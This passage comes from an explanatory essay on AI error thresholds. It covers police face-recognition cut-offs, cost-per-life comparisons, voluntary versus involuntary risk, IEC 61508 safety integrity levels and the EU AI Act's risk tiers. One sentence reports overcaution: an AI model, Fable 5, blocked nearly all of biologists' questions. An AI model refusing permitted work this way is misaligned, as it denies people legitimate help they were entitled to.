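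A common cut-off of 0.85 avoids two problems with using a stricter cut-off only for the groups with more false positives. With separate cut-offs, an operator would have to guess the ethnicity of a person in a blurry picture, and the police would be openly treating suspects differently by race. Separate cut-offs would find more true matches for White men, because going from 0.80 to 0.85 in the test lost some of those matches without avoiding any false ones. But the common cut-off of 0.85 missed fewer than 2% more true matches in the test than 0.80 did.

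### The same price for a life

There is also an economic argument for consistency. In 1995, Tammy Tengs and colleagues compared the costs of more than 500 ways of saving lives in the US. The median cost of saving one year of life was $19,000 in medicine, $48,000 in preventing injuries and $2.8 million in controlling toxic substances. In 1996, Tengs and John Graham estimated that spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures could save about 60,000 more lives a year.

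The law professor Lisa Heinzerling objected that many of the expensive measures were proposals nobody had carried out, so there was no spending on them to move elsewhere. That weakens the estimate of 60,000 lives, but it is still wasteful to spend millions in one place on a benefit that costs thousands in another.

Organisations that set AI thresholds separately can create the same kind of waste, because every cut-off implies a price for an error. But pricing harm consistently doesn't lead to a single cut-off. Suppose two hospital departments both value preventing a death at £2 million, pay £2 for a check and ignore lesser injuries. In one, a wrong dose kills one patient in ten, so an error costs £200,000 on average and the review rule gives a cut-off of 0.99999. In the other, it kills one in 1,000, so an error costs £2,000 and the cut-off is 0.999. If both used 0.99999, the second department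 would pay up to £200 million per death prevented. Tengs's findings therefore support a common price for harm, but count against a common cut-off wherever the same error does different amounts of harm.

### The case for local discretion

The main reason to let thresholds vary is that the consequences of errors and the base rates differ between uses. The police use custody photos to identify dead people as well as suspects. If the software suggests the wrong name for a body, a careful officer can rule it out with fingerprints or DNA before contacting a family. It would be sensible to use no cut-off for this and look at the best candidates. In the laboratory's test without a cut-off, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. A cut-off of 0.90 would have lost about 8% of those correct matches.

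This is a good argument for varying the cut-off by purpose, but a much weaker one for varying it by police force. A false match in a burglary case does about as much harm in Suffolk as in Norfolk. Some forces may have fewer trained staff to check candidates, but a force with too few needs a stricter cut-off, which a common minimum would still allow.

The best software can also depend on the use. *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends* (Singal, 2026) reports that in US government tests of age-estimation software, the ranking of products changed with the age threshold, the population and the image resolution. If a government required every shop and website to buy the top-ranked product, many of them could get one that doesn't suit their use.

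Another objection is that a common minimum strict enough for the most dangerous use will obstruct harmless ones, as biologists found when Anthropic blocked nearly all their questions on Fable 5. If regulators set it low enough for product tags, it will give no protection for drug doses. A single minimum works only for uses with fairly similar stakes, so regulators have to decide how finely to divide uses into classes. Too many classes would bring back the problem of 43 forces with 43 justifications.

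People may also reasonably accept more risk from something they choose. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the death rates of various activities with their benefits. For similar benefits, the public seemed willing to accept risks about 1,000 times as great from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones, such as living near a power station. On this view, someone who unlocks a phone with their face can accept an error rate that would be intolerable in a police search. People in custody don't choose to be photographed, and the inspectors found that forces had kept photos they should have deleted.

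Starr assumed that people accept the risks they live with, but they may not know about those risks or have any way to avoid them. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people about 30 activities and technologies, and they generally considered the existing risks too high. It is also hard to say what counts as voluntary. A traveller whose only alternative to a face scan is a two-hour queue has little choice. Starr's factor of 1,000 is therefore a poor basis for calculating a cut-off, but the distinction between voluntary and involuntary risks is worth keeping. It supports stricter rules for the police than for phones, and a national law can make that distinction as easily as a local force can.

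### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems and their software, offers industrial engineers a compromise between a common minimum and local discretion. One such system might close a valve before a tank overflows. The standard defines four safety integrity levels. For a system that has to act no more than once a year, each level limits the average chance that the system will fail when needed.

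| Level | Chance of failing when needed | How much it reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

The levels mean the same thing everywhere, but each industry decides which level a hazard needs. Suppose a tank would overflow once every two years without protection. If it holds a toxic chemical, its operator might tolerate one overflow in 10,000 years. The safety system would have to act 5,000 times in that period and could fail only once, which requires level 3. If the tank holds sugar syrup, the operator might tolerate one overflow in 100 years. The system could then fail one time in 50, which requires only level 1.

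A manufacturer can sell the same equipment to both operators, but the level it meets depends partly on how each one maintains it. For a simple valve with faults that only a test can reveal, the average chance of failure is roughly the yearly fault rate times the years between tests, divided by two. A valve that develops such a fault once in 100 years has a 0.5% chance of failing when needed if its owner tests it every year, which meets level 2. If another factory tests the same valve every four years, the chance is 2%, which meets only level 1. A buyer who copies the label without the maintenance schedule therefore gets less protection than the label indicates.

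Police could use a similar scale for face searches. A national body would define levels by the highest false positive rate allowed for any ethnic group, and assign a level to each purpose, such as arresting a suspect or identifying a body. Each force would then find the cut-off that met that level with its own software. This would let Suffolk keep its own product without anyone having to compare cut-offs of 0.55 and 0.64.

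The scale can also be used to judge the Home Office's reliance on human review. Even level 1 requires a tenfold reduction in risk. If the operator and the investigating officer were equally good at catching false matches and made mistakes independently, each could miss no more than about a third of them to achieve that reduction. But the officer sees only matches the operator has already confirmed, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. The police would need to plant false matches to measure how many get past both.

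Safety integrity levels don't ensure that industries spend the same amount to save a life. Two industries can tolerate different death rates and both follow the standard, so the gaps Tengs found could remain. Carmakers have their own scale, from A to D. The levels also work less well for software because programming errors, unlike a worn valve's faults, don't appear at a steady rate. IEC 61508 deals with this mainly by prescribing stricter development methods at higher levels. Its 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at levels 2 to 4.

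### The EU AI Act's risk tiers

The EU AI Act leaves less of the decision to industry. Legislators assigned uses to risk tiers themselves, and the tier determines which duties apply.

| Tier | Examples | Main effect | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions | Ban | 2 February 2025 |
| High risk: listed uses | Searching old footage for a face, scoring loan applicants | Testing, records, risk management, human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
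| High risk: regulated products | Many medical devices that use AI | Similar duties, alongside existing product rules | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes | People must be told about the AI | 2 August 2026 for most duties |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters, product tags | No specific duties | – |

The same software can fall into different tiers depending on its use. Face matching is not high-risk when it only confirms that a phone's user is its owner. It is high-risk when police use it to search recorded footage, and illegal when they use it to scan a crowd live, unless an exception applies. A bank's anomaly score would be high-risk if the bank used it to assess people's creditworthiness, but not if the bank used it to detect financial fraud, which the Act exempts.

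The exceptions to the ban on live face recognition include preventing a terrorist attack, as in Suffolk's policy, and finding missing people. A court or an independent authority normally has to authorise the use beforehand, but in an emergency the police can start without permission as long as they request it within 24 hours. A member state has to pass a law before its police can use the exceptions, and it may make the rules stricter. The Act therefore sets a common minimum and allows local discretion only to add protection.

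Two responses to the British government's consultation favour something similar. Liberty, a civil liberties group, wants live face recognition banned by default and allowed for serious needs only with independent authorisation. PROBabLE Futures' *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use* (2026) proposes low, medium and high risk classes for police technology. High-risk activities would need certified software and a regulator's permission in advance. Either plan would take the decision to use such technology during a terrorist attack away from the officer in charge, which is wise if someone is available to give approval at night.

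The Act's tiers, like the OCC's tiers for banks, do not set the cut-off. The Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and two police forces could meet that requirement with very different false positive rates.

The EU's common rules have also been subject to pressure. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. After companies lobbied for more time and the technical standards fell behind schedule, the EU postponed the first date by 16 months and the second by a year. But it had to amend the law to do so, and the delay was public. British police chiefs took only a month to undo their higher cut-off, and the public found out more than a year later.
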